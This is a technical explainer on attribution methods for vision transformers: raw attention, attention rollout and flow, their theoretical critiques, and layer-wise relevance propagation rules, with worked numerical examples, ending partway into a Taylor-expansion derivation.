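# Attention-based and relevance-based explanations of vision transformers, and the patch artefacts they carry

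## How a vision transformer reads an image, and what an attribution map claims

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into equal square patches, turning each patch into a vector, and combining information across the vectors over a series of layers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, a machine translation model in which each vector stands for a word or part of one. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the design to images with as few changes as possible. With enough training images, the resulting model matched or beat the convolutional networks that had dominated image recognition until then.

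A vision transformer outputs a class with no reasons attached. Attribution methods try to supply something like a reason by tracing the prediction back to regions of the image and drawing the result as a heat map. For vision transformers, one family of these methods combines the attention weights, which set how much each vector draws on the others. Another passes the output score backwards through every operation of the network. Maps from both families often show squares, regular grids or stray bright spots that have more to do with the patches the image is divided into than with the pictured object. Distinguishing these patterns from real evidence requires some knowledge of how the network gets from the image to the class.

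### One image through ViT-B/16

The usual example is ViT-B/16, the "Base" model with patches of 16×16 pixels, which has 12 layers and 86 million parameters. It takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels and cuts it into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16×16×3 = 768 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The model multiplies these numbers by a learned matrix E to produce the patch's token, a vector that also has 768 components. The two lengths are equal only by coincidence, since ViT-Large turns the same patch into 1,024 components. The model uses the same matrix for every patch, which will matter for the grid patterns.

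The model then puts one more vector in front of the 196, the class token. It comes from training and is the same for every image; its job is to collect what the classifier needs. Finally the model adds to each of the 197 tokens a learned vector for its place in the sequence, the position embedding:

z₀ = [x_class; x₁E; x₂E; … ; x₁₉₆E] + E_pos

Without that last term, the transformer could not distinguish the top left patch from the bottom right one. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested this with five labelled examples per ImageNet class, and accuracy was 61.4% without position embeddings and 64.2% with them. When training starts, the embeddings contain no information about the patches' two-dimensional positions. By the end, patches that lie close together have similar embeddings, and so do patches in the same row or column.

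The 197 tokens now pass through 12 blocks of identical build, each with its own weights. A block does two things in turn:

z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z

z_next = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

LN is layer normalisation. It rescales each token separately so that its components have mean zero and unit variance, then applies a learned scale and shift. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only step in which information moves from one token to another. MLP is the feed-forward layer. It processes each token separately, expanding the 768 components to 3,072, applying a non-linear function and shrinking the result back to 768. The "+ z" and "+ z′" are skip connections. They make a token's final state the sum of its starting vector and 24 updates, two from each block, and they let information bypass any block.

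Attention works as follows. Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every token, itself included, divides by √d, where d is the length of a query, and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The update is the sum of all the values under these weights. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices, this becomes

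Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Suppose a query has dot products of 16, 8 and 0 with three keys, and d = 64. Dividing them by √d = 8 gives 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division, the first weight would be about 0.9997. Longer vectors tend to have larger dot products, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products make the softmax's gradients tiny, which stalls training.

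The matrix softmax(QKᵀ/√d) is the attention map. In ViT-B/16 it has 197 rows and 197 columns, and row i lists the weights token i gives to every token, including itself. Each block runs 12 of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices and works with vectors of length 64. The block then joins the 12 outputs and multiplies them by another matrix. With 12 blocks, the model produces 144 attention maps per image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers attend to most of the image while others attend mainly to nearby patches, and that the average attention distance grows with depth.

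After block 12, the model normalises the class token once more, and a linear layer turns it into one score per class (1,000 for ImageNet). The model does not use the final states of the 196 patch tokens, so the gradient of a class score with respect to them is zero, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. In the last block, therefore, only the class token's row of each attention map affects the prediction.

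### What a score on the map means

An attribution map is an image-shaped array of scores for one model, one image and usually one class. Each score is a claim about how much a patch or pixel contributed to the model's output. Because the claim is about the model, it could be wrong even where the highlighted region looks sensible to a person.

Saying that a region "contributed" to a prediction can mean that the class score would fall if the region were missing. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) uses a more local meaning. In its method, BiCAM, a negative score marks a direction in which a very small change lowers the class score, which the paper explicitly distinguishes from removing the region. Chefer and colleagues also ask whether a good map should cover the whole object or only the few places that determine the decision. The field has settled neither what "contributed" should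 mean nor how much a map should cover, and two maps of the same prediction can differ because their makers were answering different questions.

Maps also differ in resolution. Attention-based methods produce one score per patch, or 196 scores for ViT-B/16. Chefer and colleagues arrange theirs in a 14×14 grid and enlarge it to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. Any detail finer than a patch therefore comes from the interpolation. Methods that go back to the input, for instance by taking the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel, score each of the 224×224 = 50,176 pixels separately, which gives 256 scores per patch. The finer map isn't necessarily more informative, because each type has its own artefacts.

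A method is class-specific if its map changes with the class in question. One of Su and Luo's examples is a picture of an elephant and a zebra. Their map for the class "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and the signs swap for "zebra". Raw attention maps are class-agnostic, meaning that they are the same for every class, because the model computes them before it has any class scores. Even a method that takes a class as input may not be class-specific. Chefer and colleagues found that several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation, the main backward method, gave nearly the same picture for every class. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution for video models, measures class-specificity by correlating the map for the predicted class with the map for the runner-up, with a low correlation being better.

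Faithfulness, which is how well a map reflects what the model used, is easily confused with localisation, which is how well the map coincides with the labelled object. The two agree when the model recognises the object from the pixels that show it, but image classifiers don't always do that. *Noise or Signal (2020)* found that classifiers can often identify the class from the background alone. It also measured how much a model depends on the background by comparing its accuracy on objects against backgrounds typical of their class with its accuracy on objects against random backgrounds. If a model recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water and scores badly on localisation, while a map that outlines the boat scores well but misleads the reader about what the model used.

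Conversely, a map can pass a localisation test without reflecting what the model does. Labelled objects tend to be near the centre of the picture, so a blob in the middle localises fairly well regardless of the model, and *READ* gives this tendency as a reason to test faithfulness as well. *HiLRP* (2026), a paper on relevance propagation, adds the case of a map whose scores sum to zero. In total, such a map accounts for none of the output score, but it still passes if its highest point lies on the object.

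### The standard measures

Perturbation tests are meant to measure a map's faithfulness. Positive perturbation masks the image step by step, starting with the highest-scoring regions, and records how the prediction changes. If the map is good, accuracy drops sharply early on, so the area under the curve should be small. Negative perturbation starts with the lowest-scoring regions, so the area should be large. Chefer and colleagues mask pixels and compute the area between 10% and 90% of pixels removed.

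The area between the two curves, which is the area under the negative curve minus the area under the positive one, gives a single score. Su and Luo set the 196 patches to zero one at a time in both orders, and on ImageNet their method scored 0.548 − 0.165 = 0.382 (the figures are rounded). A random order would score about zero, because starting from either end has about the same effect. Curves from different papers can be compared only after checking which direction each paper counts as better. *DAVE* (2026), another attribution method, plots class probability against the share of pixels deleted and treats the flatter curve as better, whereas in positive perturbation a flat curve is a failure.

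Segmentation overlap measures localisation. To compute it, one turns the map into a yes-or-no mask with a threshold, then divides the area the mask shares with the labelled object by the total area the two cover (intersection over union). If the mask covers 40 patches, the object covers 50, and they share 30, the overlap is 30/60 = 0.5. Researchers choose the threshold themselves. Chefer and colleagues use the map's mean, and Su and Luo use the midpoint between its lowest and highest values.

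The pointing game tests whether the highest point of the map falls inside the object's bounding box. Its energy-based version measures the share of the total attribution that lies on the object. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, calculated chance levels for both on 1,000 ImageNet images. A random point lands in the box 59% of the time, while a random map puts 18% of its attribution inside the object's exact outline. A score of 0.6 is therefore barely above chance in the pointing game but far above it in the energy-based version.

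### Why an attention weight is not a contribution

The class token's row in an attention map looks like a ready-made attribution. It has one positive weight for every patch, it costs nothing beyond the forward pass, and people commonly plot it as if it showed what mattered. But the weight is only one factor in a product. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head for token i as

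yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and f(xⱼ) is the value vector of token j after the head's output matrix. If f(xⱼ) is close to zero, a large weight on it adds next to nothing. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) has a numerical case: a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 20 adds a vector of length 2, twice what the full weight of 1.0 adds when the value has length 1.

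Kobayashi and colleagues found this effect in BERT, a trained transformer for text. The marker that separates two passages draws remarkably large attention weights, but its value vectors are small. The larger the weight, the smaller they tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. So the separator received a lot of attention but contributed little to the output. Image models use the same formula, but these figures for text can't establish how strong the effect is there.

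Lengths still leave out the sign. A value vector can push the class score up or down, and the attention weight is positive in both cases. Here is an invented example in which the class token reads from three patches, and the third column gives the effect that each value vector would have on the class score at full weight, with everything else held fixed:

| Patch | Attention weight | Effect at full weight | Contribution |
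|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | +8.0 | +0.8 |

C contributes most to the class and B counts against it, but an attention map would rank A first, B second and C last.

Leaving aside small terms, a block of ViT-B/16 has about 7.1 million weights, of which 4.7 million are in the feed-forward layer. The query and key matrices, which produce the attention map from the incoming tokens, account for 1.2 million, a sixth of the total. The block's attention map does not show what the other five sixths do to a token.

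Attention weights can still be a useful clue. In the segmentation test of Chefer and colleagues, the raw attention of the last block reached an overlap of 46.4%, against 40.8% for Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method they carried over from convolutional networks. However, this test measures localisation, and a model may well attend to the object even if the weights don't measure how much each patch contributed to the score.

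The last difficulty is that a token does not keep representing only its own patch. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers (2025)* warns against treating attention weights as importance because information mixes further with every layer and also travels along the skip connections. When the class token attends to patch token 57 in block 12, that token has already attended to all the others in 11 earlier blocks, so the information it passes on may have come from the far side of the image. A method has to trace the flow back through those blocks to measure the importance of patch 57 itself.

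## Attention rollout and attention flow

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to do this tracing, attention rollout and attention flow. Both use the attention maps from a single forward pass and need no gradients. The paper developed them for text, but the arithmetic is the same for image patches.

The starting point is one matrix per layer. First average the attention maps of all heads in the layer and call the result W. Then add the skip connection. If V holds the token states before the layer, one token per row, the states after it are roughly

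V_next = V + WV = (W + I)V

where the identity matrix I passes every token on unchanged. The rows of W + I sum to two, so halving them gives rows that sum to one again:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

In this picture, half of a token's new state comes from its old state and half from the tokens it attended to, which may include itself. This is already a simplification, because the formula applies W directly to the token states and leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layer.

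### Rollout: multiplying the layers

Rollout treats the entries of A as proportions. Suppose the class token takes 30% of its state in layer 2 from patch p2, and p2 took 25% of its own state in layer 1 from patch p1. Then this route brings 0.3 × 0.25 = 7.5% of the class token's state from p1. To get p1's full score, multiply the weights along every route that leads back to p1 and add up the results. Matrix multiplication does exactly this:

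R = A_L · … · A₂ · A₁

The class token's row of R holds each patch's score. ViT-B/16 has 197¹¹ routes, about 1.7 × 10²⁵, between the class token's final state and any one patch, and the product of the twelve matrices sums over all of them.

Here is an invented model with two layers and three tokens. In layer 1, the rows of A are as follows.

| Reading token | from class | from p1 | from p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
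| class | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| p1 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| p2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

In layer 2 only the class token's row matters, and it is (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Undoing the mixing with the identity gives the row's raw attention, (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). A plot of it would make p2 look three times as important as p1.

The next table follows each route back through layer 1. The flow columns belong to the second method.

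| Route through | Rollout, p1 | Rollout, p2 | Flow, p1 | Flow, p2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| p1 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| p2 | 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.345 | 0.275 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Rollout ranks p1 first mainly because the class token drew three times as much from p1 as from p2 in layer 1, and the skip connection carried most of that into its final state. The layer-2 attention map doesn't show this contribution. In addition, a quarter of the p2 vector that the class token reads in layer 2 came from p1. The remaining 0.38 of the class row traces back to the class token's own starting vector, which does not appear on the map.

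### Flow: weights as capacities

Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each entry as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. A route can carry no more than its narrowest pipe, so the route from the class token through p2 to p1 can carry min(0.3, 0.25) = 0.25, whereas rollout gave it 0.075. A patch's score is the most that can flow to it from the class token's final state if no pipe exceeds its capacity and every token in between passes on exactly what it receives.

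With two layers, the three routes to a patch share no pipes, so their total capacity is the sum of each route's smallest pipe capacity. With three or more layers, some routes share pipes, and this sum can exceed what the shared pipes can carry. Calculating the total then requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

Flow also ranks p1 first, 0.65 to 0.45, but its scores don't sum to one as rollout's three scores do. Flow solves a separate problem for each token, so with 0.70 for the class token the scores add up to 1.80, although only 1.0 can leave the class token at once. Abnar and Zuidema observed that flow spreads its scores over the most attended tokens, whereas rollout gives a more focused picture.

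Attention flow takes far more computation than rollout. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give O(dn²) for rollout and O(d²n⁴) for flow, or about 466,000 and 217 billion at 12 layers and 197 tokens. These are orders of growth, not running times. The rollout figure also assumes that only the class token's row is propagated, since multiplying the full matrices in the ordinary way takes about 92 million multiplications. Even so, the gap explains why rollout became common for images and flow did not. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments for computational reasons. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, suggest shrinking the network by skipping or merging layers, or by grouping tokens. On an image, grouping tokens would make an already coarse map coarser.

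### The original experiments

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a task where it is clear which word ought to matter. The model receives a sentence up to its verb, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicts whether the verb will be singular or plural. It should rely on "key", not "cabinets". They trained a small transformer with 6 layers, 8 heads and a class token, which reached 0.96 accuracy.

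For comparison they needed a measure of importance that does not depend on attention. They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the predicted probability of the correct answer changed. Then they computed the rank correlation between these changes and the class token's attention scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The averages over 2,000 test sentences were:

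| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Both methods score far higher than raw attention in the last layer, where people usually look. But raw attention in the first layer reaches 0.69, about the same as the best value of either method. This fits the idea behind both methods, that tokens in layer 1 still represent their own words and mixing makes the weights hard to read only in later layers. In this model, the first attention map alone would therefore have done as well as all six combined. Scores varied widely between sentences, with last-layer standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.24 for the two methods and 0.39 for raw attention.

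Correlations with input gradients were lower, at 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow in the last layer. Abnar and Zuidema concluded that flow is more reliable than rollout. The gradient correlations support this, but the two methods performed equally well on word removal.

The advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention nearly vanished on a larger pretrained model. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, after it had been trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. All three are weak, which matters more than the small differences between them. This test used 100 samples and did not include word removal. The original evidence for both methods is therefore strong only for one small model trained on one grammatical task.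 Abnar and Zuidema urged caution in interpreting the scores because of the methods' simplifying assumptions.

### Does flow have a theoretical guarantee?

Flow appeared to gain a theoretical basis a year later. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a payoff among players by giving each player the average amount the payoff rises when that player joins, over all possible orders of joining. It is the only division that satisfies a certain set of fairness conditions, including that a player who never changes the payoff gets nothing and that two players with the same effect get equal shares. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flows are Shapley values if the players are tokens of the same layer and the payoff is the total flow through the network. They also argued that raw attention and rollout cannot be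 Shapley values, except in degenerate cases.

Their proof assumes that blocking the flow through one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged, since tokens in the same layer are not connected to each other. Metzger and colleagues showed that this is false. Suppose a later token attends to tokens 1 and 2 with weight 0.5 each, and a token in the next layer attends to that token with weight 0.5. All the flow from tokens 1 and 2 then has to pass through a single edge of capacity 0.5. Either token alone can fill that edge, so whichever is added second contributes nothing. A token's contribution therefore depends on which other tokens are already included.

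Computing the flow only once, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky do, doesn't avoid the problem, because there can be many maximum flows. In the three-token example, the maximum total flow from the class token to the input is 1.0. One maximum flow sends 0.65 to p1, while another sends nothing to p1 and divides everything between p2 and the class token's own starting vector. The supposed Shapley value of p1 would therefore depend on which maximum flow the algorithm found.

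Metzger and colleagues repair the result by running a separate maximum flow for each token, as in the 0.65 and 0.45 above, and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' scores. They acknowledge that this makes the scores Shapley values only trivially. Any list of numbers gives the Shapley values of a game in which each group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers.

In every version the payoff is an amount of attention flow, not the class score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that their payoff does not reflect whether the prediction is correct. They say it reflects the model's confidence, but they do not measure this. A flow of 0.65 for p1 therefore does not show that p1 accounts for some share of the prediction, or that the prediction would change if p1 were missing. The guarantee that a token scores zero if it plays no part is also of little use here, because the softmax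 never gives a weight of exactly zero, so some flow reaches every patch.

### The move to images

Mehri (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, recounts that early work on vision transformers often used the raw attention of the last layer as its map. Chefer and colleagues note, however, that the paper that introduced the vision transformer already used rollout. The method has hardly changed since. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), a study of human attention biases in vision transformers, averages the 12 heads, adds the identity matrix, rescales the rows, multiplies the layers and takes the class token's row. It then enlarges the grid of patch scores to the size of the image and rescales the values so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

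In the three-token example, the last step would turn 0.345 and 0.275 into 1 and 0, and p2 would look irrelevant. After this stretching, readers can't tell from the colours whether the scores differed by a lot or a little.

Rollout also assumes a class token and attention between all patches. For this reason, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) does not apply it to Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer that has no class token and computes attention within windows of the image. For standard vision transformers, the paper argues that rollout stays closer to the model's computation than an explanation added afterwards from gradients, because the model uses the attention matrices to move information.

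Plain rollout tends to look noisy on real images, and many rollout maps come from a modified version. Gildenblat's code repository *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)* discards the lowest attention weights in every layer before multiplying the layers together. Its usage example sets the discard ratio to 0.9, which for ViT-B/16 would leave about 3,900 of the 38,809 weights in each layer, or about 20 per token. The code can also take the minimum or the maximum over the heads instead of the average. Gildenblat reports that the minimum works better than the average, and that the maximum does too when combined with discarding, but supports this only with example pictures.

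Others have adopted the setting. The *attn rollout* module in the explainability library OpenXAI defaults to 0.9. *Predicting Depression and Anxiety Risk in Dutch Neighborhoods from Street-View Images* (2024) used Gildenblat's code with a ratio of 0.8, dropping the weakest 80% of the weights. The resulting maps are crisper, but partly because of a number the user picks. A patch that many tokens each attend to a little can lose its entire score apart from what the skip connections carry, even though those small weights might have added up to a substantial score.

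*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) found that the rollout scores of six language models were concentrated on a few unimportant tokens. For some visualisations, it set to zero every value more than three standard deviations above the mean of its row. Gildenblat's filter would tend to preserve these large values because it assumes that the noise is in the small weights. That assumption holds for a vision transformer only when its strongest attention goes to the object rather than to patches that attract attention for other reasons, and the filter has no way to distinguish the two cases.

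### What the recipe assumes

*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026), which analyses a gradient-weighted successor of rollout, describes rollout as a simplified copy of the model that keeps only the attention and an identity matrix for the skip connections. The reliability of the rollout map therefore depends on how closely this copy matches the model.

Take the equal split between attention and skip connection. In the real model the relative sizes of a token's old state and its update vary with the layer and the token, and nothing keeps them equal. In the example, the raw attention stays the same when the split changes, but the scores don't:

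| Share of the skip connection | Score of p1 | Score of p2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.345 | 0.275 |
| 0.9 | 0.078 | 0.075 |

Without a skip connection, p1 scores almost twice as high as p2, but when the skip connection has a share of 0.9, the two scores are nearly equal. As the share approaches one, rollout becomes a plain sum of the class token's raw attention over the layers, which here is 0.8 for both patches. In a twelve-layer model, a share of one half also means that a route goes through attention in six layers and the skip connection in the other six on average, whatever the model really does.

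Averaging the heads weights them equally. If one head of twelve puts a weight of 0.9 on a patch while the other eleven spread their attention evenly over all 197 tokens, the average for that patch is 0.08. *There is More to Attention* (2025) objects that heads with flat attention dilute strong ones, and its method keeps the heads separate through the layers, filters each one statistically and only then combines them. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025), which works with language models that also take video, weights each head by how strongly it attends to the visual tokens. *GMAR* (2025) derives its head weights from gradients. All three replace equal weights with another rule, but a head with strong, concentrated attention may still contribute little if its value vectors are short.

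Rollout also gives every layer equal weight. This matters in the setting studied by *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026), where a small device sends only the most relevant patches of an image to a server for classification. With DeiT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, selecting patches by rollout gave lower accuracy than selecting them by the last layer's attention, except when the device sent only a small fraction of the patches. The paper attributes these results to rollout accumulating noise from the early layers and the final layers' attention drifting towards the background. Multiplying the attention matrices of only a chosen range of layers gave higher accuracy than either method. In the agreement model, the first layer was the informative one, so there seems to be no fixed rule about which layers to trust.

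Rollout's scores have no sign, like the attention weights they come from, and this is a more serious problem than any of these weightings. In the example, p1 gets 0.18 through the class token and 0.165 through the two patches. If the contribution through the class token raised the class score and the contributions through the patches lowered it just as strongly per unit, the net effect would be 0.015, but p1's rollout score would still be 0.345. Chefer and colleagues raise this objection and add that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens. Flow has the same defect because its capacities have no sign either.

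Both methods are class-agnostic, like the raw attention they start from. Abnar and Zuidema suggested adjusting the attention weights with gradients, and most of rollout's successors do so.

### What repeated multiplication does

The remaining problem lies in the product itself. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, apply a classical result about matrices whose rows are non-negative and sum to one: multiplying such matrices tends to make their rows alike. They measure this with the Dobrushin coefficient

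κ(P) = ½ max_{i,k} Σⱼ |P_ij − P_kj|

which is the largest difference between any two rows of the matrix P. It is 0 if all rows are equal and 1 if two rows have no weight in common. In layer 1 of the example, the rows of p1 and p2 differ most, and κ = 0.65.

The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so each layer's κ is below one and each layer pulls the rows closer together. The skip connection slows this down. For 197 tokens, the κ of a single mixed layer cannot fall below about 0.497, so one layer can roughly halve the differences but hardly do more. Over L layers, the upper bound is

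κ(R) ≤ 2^(−L) · (1 + κ(W₁)) · … · (1 + κ(W_L))

where W₁ to W_L are the averaged attention maps before mixing. This does not guarantee that κ(R) goes to zero, because the later attention maps could have coefficients ever closer to one.

Contraction makes the rows of the product more alike, but it does not necessarily even out the scores within a row. Suppose the layer-1 matrix of the example repeats for twelve layers. κ then falls from 0.65 to 0.65¹², about 0.006, and all three rows of the product round to (0.11, 0.73, 0.16). The class token, p1 and p2 now appear to draw on the input in the same proportions, but p1 still has more than four times the score of p2. Biccari and colleagues point out that the common row can be anything from perfectly even to concentrated on a single token.

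The map loses its connection to the class token. If every row is nearly the same, the heat map for the class token would be nearly the same as one for a patch of sky in the corner. The map shows which patches the whole network's attention leads back to, so a patch that most tokens attend to will be bright whether or not the class token attends to it in particular.

Biccari and colleagues measured the effect in transformers that estimate a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. Averaged over the test set, the rollout had a κ of 0.17 with 3 layers, 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, though the models predicted age about equally well at every depth. The common row was less even in trained models than in randomly initialised ones, so training does affect it. But Biccari and colleagues do not claim that the variables with high scores matter for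 the prediction, and they describe rollout as a diagnostic of how attention propagates rather than a faithful attribution.

These were not image models, but Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, gives figures for DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels. Averaged over 512 images, the rollout had a κ of 0.093 in the small model and 0.075 in the base model, which both have 12 layers, and 0.0022 in the 24-layer large model. Averaging over images can only lower κ compared with the typical single image, so the rows for one image may differ more than these values suggest. Still, contraction in the 12-layer models is clearly milder than in the age models of similar depth. These figures only hint at how strong it is in ViT-B/16.

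Rola concludes that the collapse in DINOv2-L happens in the rollout and not in the model. If attention mixed the tokens the way rollout models it, every patch would end up with nearly the same representation. The patch tokens would then be useless for labelling an image pixel by pixel or estimating depth from a single photograph, but DINOv2-L's are good enough for both. Rollout gives the skip connection a share of one half, which is wrong for DINOv2 because the model scales its updates by learned factors. Rollout also leaves out the value matrices, feed-forward layers and normalisation. At least one of these differences must explain why the patches stay distinct.

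## Layer-wise relevance propagation, and the four operations that make it hard in a transformer

Rollout accounts only for attention and skip connections. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the class score and works backwards through every operation the network performed, including the value matrices and feed-forward layers. It can assign negative scores, and it can score individual pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method for image classifiers two years before the first transformer appeared.

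They define LRP by a constraint that many different algorithms can satisfy. The relevance of the output is the class score f(x), and the relevances in each earlier layer must add up to the same amount:

f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σₚ Rₚ

Here j runs over the neurons of one layer, i over those of the layer before it, and p over the pixels. This property, called conservation, lets a reader interpret a pixel's score as a share of the class score, but it is a weak requirement. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that a map that spreads the class score evenly over all pixels and a map that assigns it all to the first pixel both satisfy it. The meaning of the pixel scores therefore has to come from the rule for dividing relevance.

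### The basic rule

A neuron j adds up its weighted inputs and a bias, zⱼ = Σᵢ xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ, and applies an activation function to the result. The basic rule divides the neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions xᵢwᵢⱼ. Each input then adds up what it receives from all the neurons it feeds:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

The activation function does not appear in the formula because it has only one input, which takes all the relevance.

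Here is an invented network with two inputs, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 2, and two hidden neurons with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero: h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) = 1 and h₂ = max(0, x₂) = 2. The class score is h₁ + 2h₂ = 5. Going backwards, h₁ contributed 1 to the score and h₂ contributed 4, so these are their relevances. Because x₁ contributed 3 to h₁ and x₂ contributed −2, the relevance of h₁ divides into 3 for x₁ and −2 for x₂. All the relevance of h₂ goes to x₂. In total, x₁ receives 3 and x₂ receives −2 + 4 = 2, which add up to the class score.

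In a ReLU network like this one, the basic rule gives the same scores as a simpler method called Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the gradient of the class score with respect to it. Near this input the class score equals x₁ + x₂, so both gradients are 1 and the scores are again 3 and 2. This connection is useful for analysing transformers because it lets us study relevance through derivatives.

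A bias also receives a share of the relevance. If h₁ had a bias of 1, its sum would be 2, and a relevance of 1 would divide into 1.5 for x₁, −1 for x₂ and 0.5 for the bias. The inputs would then hold only half of the relevance. Bach and colleagues allow the bias's share to be redistributed over the inputs if necessary. Biases usually matter little in ordinary layers, but two of the operations in a transformer behave as if they had a very large bias.

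### The ε-rule, the positive-only rule and the γ-rule

The basic rule becomes unstable when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel. With contributions of 3 and −2.99, the sum is 0.01, and a relevance of 1 turns into 300 and −299. The ε-rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

For contributions of 3 and −2, a tiny ε leaves the relevance scores at about 3 and −2. A larger ε shrinks the scores but absorbs some of the relevance. With ε = 0.25, the inputs get 2.4 and −1.6, so a fifth of the total relevance is lost.

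The positive-only rule, or z⁺-rule, ignores negative contributions and divides the relevance among the positive ones. It gives relevances of 1 and 0 in the same example. It is a special case of a rule by Bach and colleagues that treats positive and negative contributions separately, with an adjustable weight for each.

The γ-rule lies between the two. It counts positive contributions more heavily, by a factor of 1 + γ. With zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and a superscript plus to mark the positive part of a number, the rule for zⱼ > 0 is

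Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ + γzᵢⱼ⁺) / (zⱼ + γΣₖ zₖⱼ⁺) · Rⱼ

If zⱼ is negative, the rule strengthens the negative contributions instead. With γ = 1, the contributions 3 and −2 become 6 and −2, their sum becomes 4, and the inputs get 1.5 and −0.5. Setting γ to zero recovers the basic rule, and a very large γ gives the positive-only rule. In the small network, the choice of rule has these effects:

| Rule | h₁ to x₁ | h₁ to x₂ | Total for x₁ | Total for x₂ |
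|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, tiny ε | 3 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| γ-rule, γ = 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| γ-rule, very large γ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

All three pairs add up to 5, but the ε-rule ranks x₁ first and the other two rank x₂ first. Removing each input in turn supports the second ranking, since the class score falls from 5 to 4 without x₁ and to 3 without x₂. The ε-rule gives x₁ a relevance of 3 because it does not account for the ReLU, which would stop h₁ at zero. But the positive-only rule can also fail. If x₁ − x₂ were itself the class score, with no ReLU, removing x₂ would raise it from 1 to 3, and the rule would still give x₂ a relevance of zero.

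Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) report in *AttnLRP* that gradients become noisy in models with many layers, and that rules close to Gradient × Input inherit this noise. They saw it clearly in vision transformers but not in language models, and they use the γ-rule only for vision transformers. The right γ depends on the model and the dataset, so the user has to tune it.

### What Taylor expansion justifies

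Bach and colleagues chose their rules largely by heuristics. Montavon and colleagues looked for a justification in the Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its gradient there. Suppose x̃ is a root, an input for which the class score is zero. To first order,

f(x) ≈ Σₚ (∂f/∂xₚ at x̃) · (xₚ − x̃ₚ)

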